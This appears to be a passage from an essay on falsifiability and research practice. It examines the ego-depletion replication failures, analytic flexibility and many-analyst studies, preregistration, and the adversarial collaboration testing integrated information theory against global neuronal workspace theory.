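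The two procedures also make reported effort look like a poor guide to depletion. Writing a story without "a" and "n" felt far harder than writing an ordinary one (d = 3.09), but it hardly changed performance on the second task (d = 0.01). The letter-crossing rule felt only moderately harder than the easy one (d = 0.46), yet the difference on the second task was larger, though not significant (d = 0.12). The second tasks differed, and one may have been more sensitive, but a theory linking effort to depletion would predict a larger effect after the writing task.

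Defenders also cite Dang's reanalysis of the 2016 data, which found that people in the depletion group who reported more fatigue did worse afterwards. Baumeister takes this as a sign that the theory held wherever the first task had caused depletion. But the experiment randomly assigned people to groups, not to levels of fatigue. Someone who is bad at this kind of task will probably find the hard version tiring and then do badly on the next task too, whether or not the first one used up any self-control. The easy version would not reveal this difference in ability, so the pattern could appear only in the depletion group.

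The theory has become harder to test. Experimenters found that depleted people could perform well again if offered a good reward, which they could not do if their supply were gone. Baumeister and Vohs now hold that people conserve their energy when it runs low but can still use it for things that matter enough to them. Lurquin and Miyake object, much as Popper did to Adler's theory, that this makes the theory "flexible enough to fit any data", because it does not specify when people will conserve energy and when they will use it. It can explain a drop in performance as conservation, or the absence of a drop as a sign that the task mattered to them.

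The revised theory can still be tested, because it adds that people who compensate for depletion by trying harder are more depleted afterwards, and an experiment could fail to find this. Vohs and colleagues also asked participants how motivated they were during the second task, and the two groups gave almost the same answers. A defender who says the depleted group tried harder would have to explain why its members did not notice.

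### How to find an effect that is not there

Psychologists can protect an effect without any excuse if they have enough freedom in how they analyse the data. In *False-Positive Psychology* (2011), Joseph Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn measured how much harm this freedom can do. They simulated 15,000 experiments in which there was nothing to find, because the scores of every group came from the same random distribution. Each group began with 20 people. A researcher who runs one test, chosen in advance, should get a significant result in 5 per cent of such experiments. The simulation then allowed four common liberties:

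1. The researcher measures two related outcomes, and tests each one and their average. False positives rise to 9.5 per cent.
2. The researcher tests the data, and if the result is not significant, adds 10 people to each group and tests again. This alone gives 7.7 per cent.
3. The researcher also tries adjusting for the participants' sex, and looks for an effect that differs between men and women. This gives 11.7 per cent.
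4. The researcher runs three conditions and reports any two of them, or a trend across all three. This gives 12.6 per cent.

Each liberty looks harmless, but together they multiply the chances of finding a significant result. Combining the first two gives a false-positive rate of 14.4 per cent, the first three 30.9 per cent and all four 60.7 per cent. The last figure is about the chance of getting at least one false positive in 18 independent tests at the 5 per cent level, since 1 − 0.95¹⁸ is roughly 0.60.

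Without these liberties, a significant result from a test that detects a true effect 80 per cent of the time has a likelihood ratio of 0.80/0.05 = 16. With all four liberties, the ratio cannot exceed 1/0.607, or about 1.6, even if a true effect always produces a significant result. This can happen without dishonesty, because researchers who expect an effect will naturally think that the analysis that shows it is the right one.

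Simmons and his colleagues illustrated the point with a real experiment in which students listened to a song. By adjusting for the age of each student's father and leaving out a third condition, they got the impossible result that hearing the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" made people nearly a year and a half younger.

The simulation also weakens one of Baumeister's arguments. He points out that hundreds of published studies found that depletion makes performance worse and almost none found that it makes performance better, whereas luck should produce both results equally often. That is true of luck alone, but researchers who expect a decline will stop analysing when they find one, and will keep analysing or leave the data unpublished when they find an improvement. So we should expect a record about this one-sided whether or not the effect is real.

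The 36-laboratory study shows how much room there was even in a carefully planned experiment. Its published results include these, with positive numbers meaning worse performance after depletion:

| Analysis | People | d | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main analysis, all tasks | 2,461 | 0.06 | −0.02 to 0.14 |
| Puzzles, time and attempts combined | 1,216 | 0.12 | −0.01 to 0.24 |
| Puzzles, time only | 1,216 | 0.15 | 0.02 to 0.29 |
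| Puzzles, attempts only | 1,217 | 0.05 | −0.06 to 0.17 |
| Guessing questions | 1,245 | 0.01 | −0.10 to 0.12 |

A researcher free to choose the measure could have reported only the time people spent on the puzzles and announced a success. The difference was 27 seconds out of about 17 minutes, compared with more than ten minutes in the radish experiment. The result also depended on which participants were included. The preregistered rules excluded 30 per cent of them, for reasons such as making too many errors or using a phone. With everyone included, the overall effect was 0.08 and statistically significant.

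Baumeister says a journal editor had the paper feature the failed analysis and bury the successful one in an online supplement. But the paper's abstract reports both results, and the failed analysis was the one the researchers had committed to beforehand. None of these choices restores an effect close to 0.62.

### The same data in many hands

To find out how much flexibility in analysis matters outside simulations, researchers have given the same data to many teams. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018), Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues gave 29 teams the same records from four European football leagues and asked whether referees give more red cards to players with dark skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect in that direction and nine did not. Their estimates of a dark-skinned player's odds of getting a red card ranged from 0.89 to 2.93 times those of a light-skinned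 player, with a median of 1.31.

Rotem Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues did the same with brain scans in 2020. Seventy teams tested nine hypotheses about which regions respond when people decide whether to accept a gamble. No two teams processed the scans in the same way. For five of the hypotheses, between 21 and 37 per cent of the teams reported a significant result. The teams' underlying maps of brain activity were much more alike than their conclusions. Much of the disagreement arose when teams decided whether similar maps supported a hypothesis.

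Katrin Auspurg and Josef Brüderl objected in 2021 that the research teams analysing the football data had not all answered the same question. The question could be whether dark-skinned players get more red cards overall, or whether a referee treats two players differently when they differ only in skin colour. Adjusting for a player's position brings an analysis closer to the second question. When Auspurg and Brüderl chose one precise question and worked out which adjustments it required, the results fell within a narrow range.

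Some of the spread is therefore not arbitrary. But this is only partly reassuring, because a single researcher with a vague hypothesis can choose the question after seeing the answers as easily as they can choose the adjustments. The objection also doesn't fit every study so well, since the brain-imaging teams had specific hypotheses and still disagreed. In *Same Data, Different Analysts* (2025), Elliot Gould and colleagues gave two sets of ecological data to 174 teams. Most teams agreed that young blue tits grow less when they have more siblings, though their estimates ranged from a large effect to almost none. On whether grass hinders eucalyptus seedlings, the average effect was close to zero, but about a third of the results were significant, some in each direction. Other analysts reviewed the analyses and rated those with unusual results no worse than the rest.

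These projects each used one or two data sets, which the organisers might have picked because they were difficult. Balazs Aczel and colleagues avoided this in *Investigating the Analytical Robustness of the Social and Behavioural Sciences* (2026) by sampling 100 published studies. At least five analysts reanalysed a claim from each. Only 34 per cent of the new analyses came within 0.05 of the original effect size (Cohen's d). But 74 per cent reached the same conclusion as the original, 24 per cent found no effect or an unclear one, and 2 per cent reached the opposite conclusion. Flexibility in analysis can often turn a weak result into a success or a failure, but it seldom turns strong evidence against a claim into evidence for it.

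The spread in results alone would not protect anyone's theory if analysts chose their methods at random, but George Borjas and Nate Breznau found that they do not always do so. They used an earlier project in which 71 teams stated their views on immigration and then studied whether it reduces public support for welfare programmes. Teams that favoured immigration tended to find more positive effects than teams that opposed it, largely because they set up their analyses differently.

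### Do the remedies work?

Preregistration removes the freedom that Simmons and his colleagues described if researchers keep to what they registered, but often they don't. Olmo van den Akker and colleagues compared 459 psychology preregistrations with the resulting articles and found that about half of the studies left out a registered hypothesis and more than half added a new one. In another comparison, published in 2024, they found that preregistered studies had larger samples than similar studies without preregistration, but reported about as many positive results and similar effect sizes. The same year, *Nature Human Behaviour* retracted a paper that had credited preregistration and other careful methods with making new findings highly replicable. The researchers had said their analyses were preregistered, but the analysis behind the main claim was not.

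A stricter version, the registered report, seems to do better. A journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish before anyone has the results, so neither the researchers nor the editor gains from a positive result. In 2021 Anne Scheel and colleagues found that 44 per cent of registered reports in psychology supported their first hypothesis, compared with 96 per cent of ordinary articles. Some of this gap may arise because researchers use registered reports for claims they already doubt, but it is hard to believe that 96 per cent of the first hypotheses in ordinary articles are true.

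Preregistering a plan does not fix its flaws. Vohs and colleagues had not expected their rules to exclude nearly a third of the participants, and wrote that they should perhaps have registered a plan for relaxing them. Other precautions worked as intended. An independent researcher swapped the labels in the data before the analysts saw the data, which is a form of blind analysis. Vohs and Schmeichel got the data only after the main tests were done.

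Studies run across many laboratories have enough participants to measure small effects, and they are published whatever they find. Baumeister suspects that they often fail to find effects because the format favours computer tasks over dealing with live people. He may be right about particular experiments, but the format can detect effects that exist. In 2014 Richard Klein and colleagues repeated 13 psychological experiments with 36 groups of participants, largely by computer, and found ten of the effects again. The 2025 study that Baumeister welcomes as a triumph also used many laboratories and computer tasks, and tested some participants online.

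More laboratories would not make up for the lack of an agreed measure of willpower, since all 36 can use the same doubtful one. The 2021 project did, however, commit some of the theory's supporters to accepting a contrary result. Before the analysis, Vohs and colleagues registered the conclusion they would draw if the effect was not significant, and they then published that conclusion, which was that depletion is "not as reliable or robust as previously assumed". Baumeister, who was not a co-author, did not draw that conclusion.

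## Theories of consciousness: an agreed test and the dispute over its result

Baumeister could dismiss the 36-laboratory study more easily because he had never agreed to its terms. Neuroscientists who study consciousness tried to avoid this problem by having the leading defenders of two rival theories plan one experiment together and agree beforehand on what would count as failure. Both theories failed some of the agreed tests, and their defenders blamed most of the failures on something other than the theories.

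### Two theories and what they predict

Consciousness here means subjective experience, such as what it is like to see a face. Giulio Tononi, who proposed integrated information theory (IIT) in 2004, starts from features he thinks every experience has. For instance, an experience is unified, and it is this experience and no other. He infers that the parts of a conscious system must influence one another in ways the separate parts cannot account for. A quantity called Φ (phi) measures how much they do so, and according to IIT, the whole pattern of influences is identical to the experience. Tononi and his colleagues expect Φ to be highest at the back of the cortex, where neurons form dense, grid-like networks. If someone looks at a face for a second and a half, activity there should last as long as the experience does, and areas that respond to faces should stay in synchrony with areas that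 process contours and positions.

Stanislas Dehaene and Jean-Pierre Changeux developed global neuronal workspace theory. According to the theory, many brain processes run at once without consciousness. Something becomes conscious when a far-reaching network, which includes the prefrontal cortex behind the forehead, amplifies it and broadcasts it to the rest of the brain. A sudden burst of activity, called ignition, occurs at that moment. The burst only updates the workspace, so it can die away while a person is still seeing a picture on a screen. When the picture disappears, there should be a second burst, because the blank screen is something new to be conscious of.

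### An agreement between rivals

In an adversarial collaboration, supporters of rival theories design an experiment together and record, before they see the results, what each theory predicts and which results would count against it. The Cogitate Consortium began planning such a test of IIT and workspace theory in 2018, the first in a series of these projects funded by the Templeton World Charity Foundation. Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2023) published the plan in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace*. Its authors included Dehaene and Tononi, as well as Melanie Boly and Christof Koch, who also support IIT.

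*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) reported the first experiment. The 256 participants saw faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes, one at a time, for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds each. In some blocks they watched for a particular face and a particular object, so the letters and shapes were clearly visible but did not matter to the task. In other blocks they watched for a particular letter and shape instead. This let the analysts look for brain activity that accompanied seeing a picture whether or not the picture mattered to the task. Each picture faced left, right or forward, but its direction never mattered to the task.

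The team scanned 120 people with functional MRI, which locates activity well but is slow, and 102 with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which is fast but locates activity only roughly. It recorded from the other 34, who were epilepsy patients, through electrodes already in their brains for medical reasons. Electrodes are fast and precise, but they record only where surgeons have placed them. Researchers committed to neither theory collected and analysed the data. For the MRI and MEG data, they developed the analysis on a third of the participants and ran the final tests on the rest.

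The agreement also made both theories less vague. According to the supplement to *Adversarial testing* (2025), as of 2018 no one had published a precise list of the brain areas in IIT's "posterior hot zone" or workspace theory's "fronto-parietal network", and people had used this vagueness to interpret findings in their own favour. Each side had to supply such a list, and the lists became final in June 2022, before the main analysis.

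### What passed and what failed

The main results on the three preregistered predictions were these:

| Prediction | IIT (back of the cortex) | Workspace theory (prefrontal cortex) |
|---|---|---|
| The area holds information about what the person sees | Yes, both the kind of picture and which way it faced | The kind of picture, but hardly any sign of which way it faced |
| Activity follows the experience over time | Yes, some activity lasted as long as the picture | A burst when the picture appeared, but none when it vanished |
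| Areas work in synchrony | Only briefly | Not on the preregistered measure |

For the first prediction, the analysts trained a computer program to tell from brain activity what a person was seeing. The program could tell faces from objects more than 95 per cent of the time using electrodes at the back of the cortex, and about 70 per cent of the time using those in the prefrontal cortex. Guessing would give 50 per cent. Activity at the back of the cortex also allowed the program to tell which way a face was pointing. With prefrontal activity, it could do this only in the MEG data, where it was right 35 per cent of the time, against 33 for guessing. That difference may have come from signals leaking in from the back of the head.

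Workspace theory failed most clearly on the second prediction. Of 655 prefrontal electrodes, 123 responded when a picture appeared, but none showed the predicted bursts both when it appeared and when it vanished. A less restricted search found one electrode with two bursts, but they came earlier than predicted. Poor sensitivity is an unlikely explanation, because the same analysis found the pattern in ten electrodes in visual areas.

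IIT met the agreed criterion for this prediction, though only 25 of 657 electrodes at the back of the cortex stayed active for as long as the picture was shown. The result hardly favours IIT over workspace theory, because, as Dehaene pointed out, workspace theory also predicts lasting activity in visual areas but classifies it as unconscious. Information about which way a face pointed also faded from the back of the cortex after half a second, although the face stayed on the screen.

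IIT's central failure was on the third prediction. Face and object areas did synchronise with early visual areas, but only for the first three quarters of a second, at low frequencies, and mostly because both had reacted to the picture appearing. Workspace theory failed here too. The team then tried a different measure, based on the strength of the signals instead of their timing, and found the links between prefrontal and visual areas that workspace theory predicts. But it added this measure only after finding no such links with the planned one, and Simmons and his colleagues showed that this kind of freedom can produce false successes.

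### From the theory to the electrode

IIT says nothing about electrodes. To get from its central claim to a measurement, its supporters needed a chain of further assumptions:

1. An experience is identical to a pattern of causes and effects in the brain.
2. Someone who sees a face sees its contours and position as belonging to it, so the neurons responsible for each must influence one another.
3. These neurons lie in the fusiform face area and in V1 and V2, the first visual areas of the cortex.
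4. Neurons that influence one another in this way fire in synchrony for as long as the experience lasts.
5. Participants experience a picture for as long as it is on the screen.
6. The synchrony appears as a steady relation between the rhythms of the two areas, in a range of frequencies that the analysis covers.
7. The recordings sample the right areas well enough to show it.

The chosen measure was pairwise phase consistency. Let θⱼ be how far one area's rhythm runs ahead of the other's in trial j, expressed as an angle. The measure is the average, over all pairs of trials j and k, of

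cos(θⱼ − θₖ).

If the angles in three trials are 10°, 20° and 30°, the average is 0.97. If the rhythms are unrelated, the average is close to 0 over many trials. Two areas can also score highly without influencing each other, because each picture may trigger the same response in both.

In the supplement, Boly, Koch and Tononi accepted that the experiment had not confirmed the prediction, but blamed the last two links. Only 12 electrodes lay in V1 and V2, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. The team had also relaxed its rule that included electrodes must show sustained activity, and the MEG signals mixed active areas with suppressed ones. Boly and her colleagues also suggested that the synchrony might occur at lower frequencies than the gamma range, the fast rhythms they had expected.

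The complaint about electrodes is reasonable. Ferrante and colleagues found similar results when they used only active electrodes, but their statistical evidence was weak. Depending on the comparison, the electrode recordings were between 1.15 and 4.9 times as probable if the predicted synchrony was absent as if it was present. The suggestion about frequency is less convincing, because the team had looked at low frequencies and found synchrony that did not last.

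It is unclear whether lasting synchrony at low frequencies would have counted as a success. Chis-Ciure (2026) found in *No Support Beyond Reach* that the preregistration's main table of criteria did not restrict the frequency, although the *Nature* article and IIT's supporters both describe the prediction as one about gamma rhythms.

### Dehaene's reply

Defending workspace theory, Dehaene stressed that the prefrontal cortex had ignited when pictures appeared, even pictures irrelevant to the task, and thought this more important than the negative results. He attributed the difficulty of reading from prefrontal activity which way a face pointed to the mixing of neurons with different preferences, whose signals blur together when an electrode records tens of thousands of them at once. In a February 2026 lecture, Dehaene (2026) again cited single-neuron recordings as evidence for a detailed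 prefrontal code. In the experiment he cited, neurons for upward and downward motion switched on and off as the perceived direction changed, and the researchers inferred that direction from eye movements without asking for a report.

This evidence may explain the missing information about orientation, but not the missing burst when a picture vanished. To explain that, Dehaene rejected the assumption that participants experience a picture for as long as it is on the screen. He thought they had noticed each picture briefly and then thought about other things, so they never consciously registered its disappearance.

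The basis for Dehaene's explanation was already in the 2023 plan, which predicted a burst at the end only if people consciously detect the picture's disappearance, and described the workspace as free to turn to other thoughts while a picture stays the same. But the plan, which Dehaene had signed, also assumed that participants would experience each picture throughout. In a separate experiment, the team gave people a surprise memory test, which showed that they had seen the pictures but did not show for how long. His explanation is therefore possible, but he should have insisted on a better check before the experiment.

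*Beyond Cortical Signatures* (2026) argues that the study's more important lesson is about the measurements, not the theories. This is plausible for IIT's missing synchrony but less so for the missing burst, as the article concedes, because the prefrontal electrodes had responded strongly to the same pictures a moment earlier.

### Did the failures reach the core?

Ferrante and colleagues distinguish each theory's mathematical or computational core from its proposed location in the brain, and say that only the location could be tested directly. The case that IIT's core was not tested is strong, because nobody measured Φ. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated information theory*, argue that at present nobody can. The formula requires the probability of a system's next state given its present state alone. At the scales on which neuroscientists usually describe the brain,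 the next state also depends on earlier ones, so the formula gives no definite answer. It also has to be maximised over every way of dividing the brain into units and time into steps, and no one has worked out how to do that. Supporters therefore could not calculate from Φ that the synchrony must occur. They thought it likely, and they can give up that assumption without changing the formula.

Workspace theory could survive in a similar way if the workspace turned out to depend less on the prefrontal cortex than Dehaene thinks.

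The consortium counters that such retreats create problems for the theories, because supporters had chosen these locations and signals for reasons that came from the core. If the neurons behind a unified experience need not be in synchrony, IIT's supporters have to find another sign of unity in the brain. Workspace theory's predictions are tied more closely to its core. A picture's disappearance is an obvious change in experience, and if the workspace contains whatever is conscious, the change should leave some trace there. Likewise, if people were conscious of which way a face pointed and the brain never broadcast it, then broadcasting is not what makes something conscious. Dehaene can avoid both conclusions only if participants were not conscious of these things, and the experiment did not measure whether they were.

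The failures therefore count more against the core of workspace theory than against the core of IIT. After the first results became public in 2023, *The Consciousness of Neuroscience* also judged that IIT had not won but that its rival had done worse. But IIT's core was less affected partly because it is so far from anything neuroscientists can measure, which hardly counts in its favour.

### Is integrated information theory pseudoscience?

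Some of IIT's critics think this distance disqualifies it. The consortium presented its first results to an audience that summer, at an event that Quanta Magazine's *What a Contest of Consciousness Theories Really Proved* (2023) called a "stagy showdown". Monash Lens' *How does consciousness work* recounts that many researchers then signed an open letter arguing that IIT was false and was not scientific. Zimmer (2025) reported in The New York Times that the study had met the kind of conflict its organisers had hoped to avoid.

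In 2025 a group of critics calling themselves "IIT-Concerned" restated the charge in *Nature Neuroscience*. They argued that the theory's central claims remain unsupported because experiments measure quantities other than Φ. They also objected that IIT implies panpsychism, the view that consciousness exists almost everywhere in matter. Tononi and his colleagues replied that the dispute is between two paradigms, one that starts from experience and one that treats consciousness as a kind of computation.

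Barrett and colleagues defend IIT against some of these criticisms. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson pointed out in 2014 that a grid of idle logic gates could have any Φ, however high, if it were big enough, which seems to make it more conscious than a person. Barrett and colleagues answer that a high Φ does not mean a rich experience. According to IIT, an idle grid would experience only empty space, without change or even a sense of time. They also see nothing in IIT's panpsychism that conflicts with science. These replies make the theory less absurd but no easier to test, because nobody can find out what a grid experiences.

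On the evidence, however, they largely agree with the critics. The best-known success inspired by IIT is a test that stimulates the brain with a magnetic pulse. In people who are awake, the response is complex and spreads widely, while in deep sleep or under anaesthesia it is simpler and stays local. Doctors have used the test to assess patients who cannot respond. Supporters sometimes say that such measures approximate Φ, but Barrett and colleagues compare them to using a country's economic output to judge its standard of living. An approximation has a known maximum error, and no one can calculate that error for Φ because it has no definite value in a brain. Weaker versions of IIT, and arguably workspace theory, also predict the test's results.

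"Pseudoscience" seems the wrong word for IIT, whose supporters agreed to predictions that could fail and then admitted that one had. But the critics are right that the core of the theory cannot be tested at present. Despite IIT's mathematics, its central quantity is too poorly defined to be calculated for any brain, so no measurement of a brain can contradict it. Popper made a similar objection to Adler's theory, which he found too vague for any behaviour to contradict.

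### Deciding in advance what a result can show

The consortium had agreed on what would count as failure, but not on which part of a theory would have failed. In 2024 Chis-Ciure, Lucia Melloni and Georg Northoff proposed an index that ranks each measure by how much of a theory would have to change if a prediction about that measure failed. The scale runs from no change to replacing the whole framework.

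Another approach is to draw the theory as a graph, with claims as points and arrows showing which claims depend on which. Niccolò Negro and colleagues did this for IIT in 2026 and scored each claim with PageRank, a formula first used to rank web pages, in which a point is important if other important points lead to it. The synchrony prediction scored highest among IIT's predictions about the brain. Two years earlier, Negro had called the same prediction quite peripheral because it relies on so many auxiliary assumptions.

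In *No Support Beyond Reach*, Chis-Ciure argues that both verdicts can be right and that neither settles the question. A graph shows how claims depend on one another, but two scientists can accept the same graph and still disagree about whether a failure counts against the theory or the electrodes. His solution, the Reach Principle, is that a success may count in favour of part of a theory only if a matching failure would have counted against the same part. For each possible result, researchers would have to write down what it would count against and what the theory's supporters have agreed to change.

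Part of this follows from probability. Suppose that IIT's core has a 50 per cent chance of being true, and that synchrony has a 60 per cent chance of appearing if the core is true and a 40 per cent chance if it is false. Finding synchrony would raise the core's probability to 60 per cent, and not finding it must then lower the probability to 40. The two effects can differ in size. If the chances of synchrony are instead 10 per cent and 1 per cent, a success raises the core's probability from 50 to 91 per cent, while a failure lowers it only to about 48. A supporter may therefore say that failure would matter much less than success, but must accept that it would matter to some degree.

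By this standard, both camps claimed too much. Dehaene treated the burst of activity when pictures appeared as support for workspace theory, but attributed the lack of a second burst when they disappeared to the participants' attention. Boly, Koch and Tononi wrote that the results corroborate IIT's claim that the back of the cortex is sufficient for consciousness. But the experiment only recorded activity, and the prefrontal cortex was active too, so it could not have shown that the back of the cortex is sufficient. Chis-Ciure notes that nothing in the preregistration would have stopped IIT's supporters from claiming lasting synchrony as support for the whole theory.

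Supporters of a theory could satisfy the principle by listing a result that would count only very slightly against the theory's core, as Chis-Ciure acknowledges. Scientists also need to state how probable each result is on each theory, as Andrew Corcoran and colleagues recommended in 2023. These theories are so loosely connected to brain activity that the probabilities would be little better than guesses, but stating them beforehand would at least show who had expected what.

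### Revisions that take a risk

Both sides are entitled to revise their theories. Following Lakatos, one can call a revision legitimate if it rules out some result that the old theory allowed, or that nobody has yet looked for, and if someone then tests for that result. A revision that only accommodates the last failure is evasive. Chis-Ciure adds that revising a theory does not erase the old version's failure, and that the old version's direct support carries over only to the parts that stayed the same.

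Dehaene's explanation could meet this standard. He suggested giving participants a reason to care when a picture disappears, for instance by having the object slip behind a screen, and asking them how long they had kept the image in mind. If people clearly noticed the disappearance and the prefrontal cortex still did not respond, he could no longer attribute the missing response to inattention. IIT's supporters could name a lower frequency and predict that denser recordings will show synchrony at that frequency for as long as a picture is visible. If they say only that there must be synchrony at some frequency in some neurons, almost no result could refute their revision.

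Some of the tests are under way. The consortium planned a second experiment in which participants fail to notice some of the pictures, so that analysts can compare the pictures people saw with those they missed. It has also published its data, including the recordings in *An open multi-center MEG-EEG dataset for studying conscious visual perception* (2026), so others can test rival explanations. In August 2026 Corcoran, Tononi and colleagues published a joint review comparing IIT with another rival, predictive processing, which holds that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input.

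*Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, February 2026) sets out a plan for testing both theories in monkeys and mice. Researchers can record from many more neurons in animals than in people, and can interfere with brain areas to see what changes. Boly, Koch and Tononi have already said that a person whose prefrontal cortex was switched off would still experience faces, while workspace theory gives that area a necessary role. But animals cannot say what they experience, so both sides will have to agree beforehand on what behaviour would show that a monkey has seen a face.
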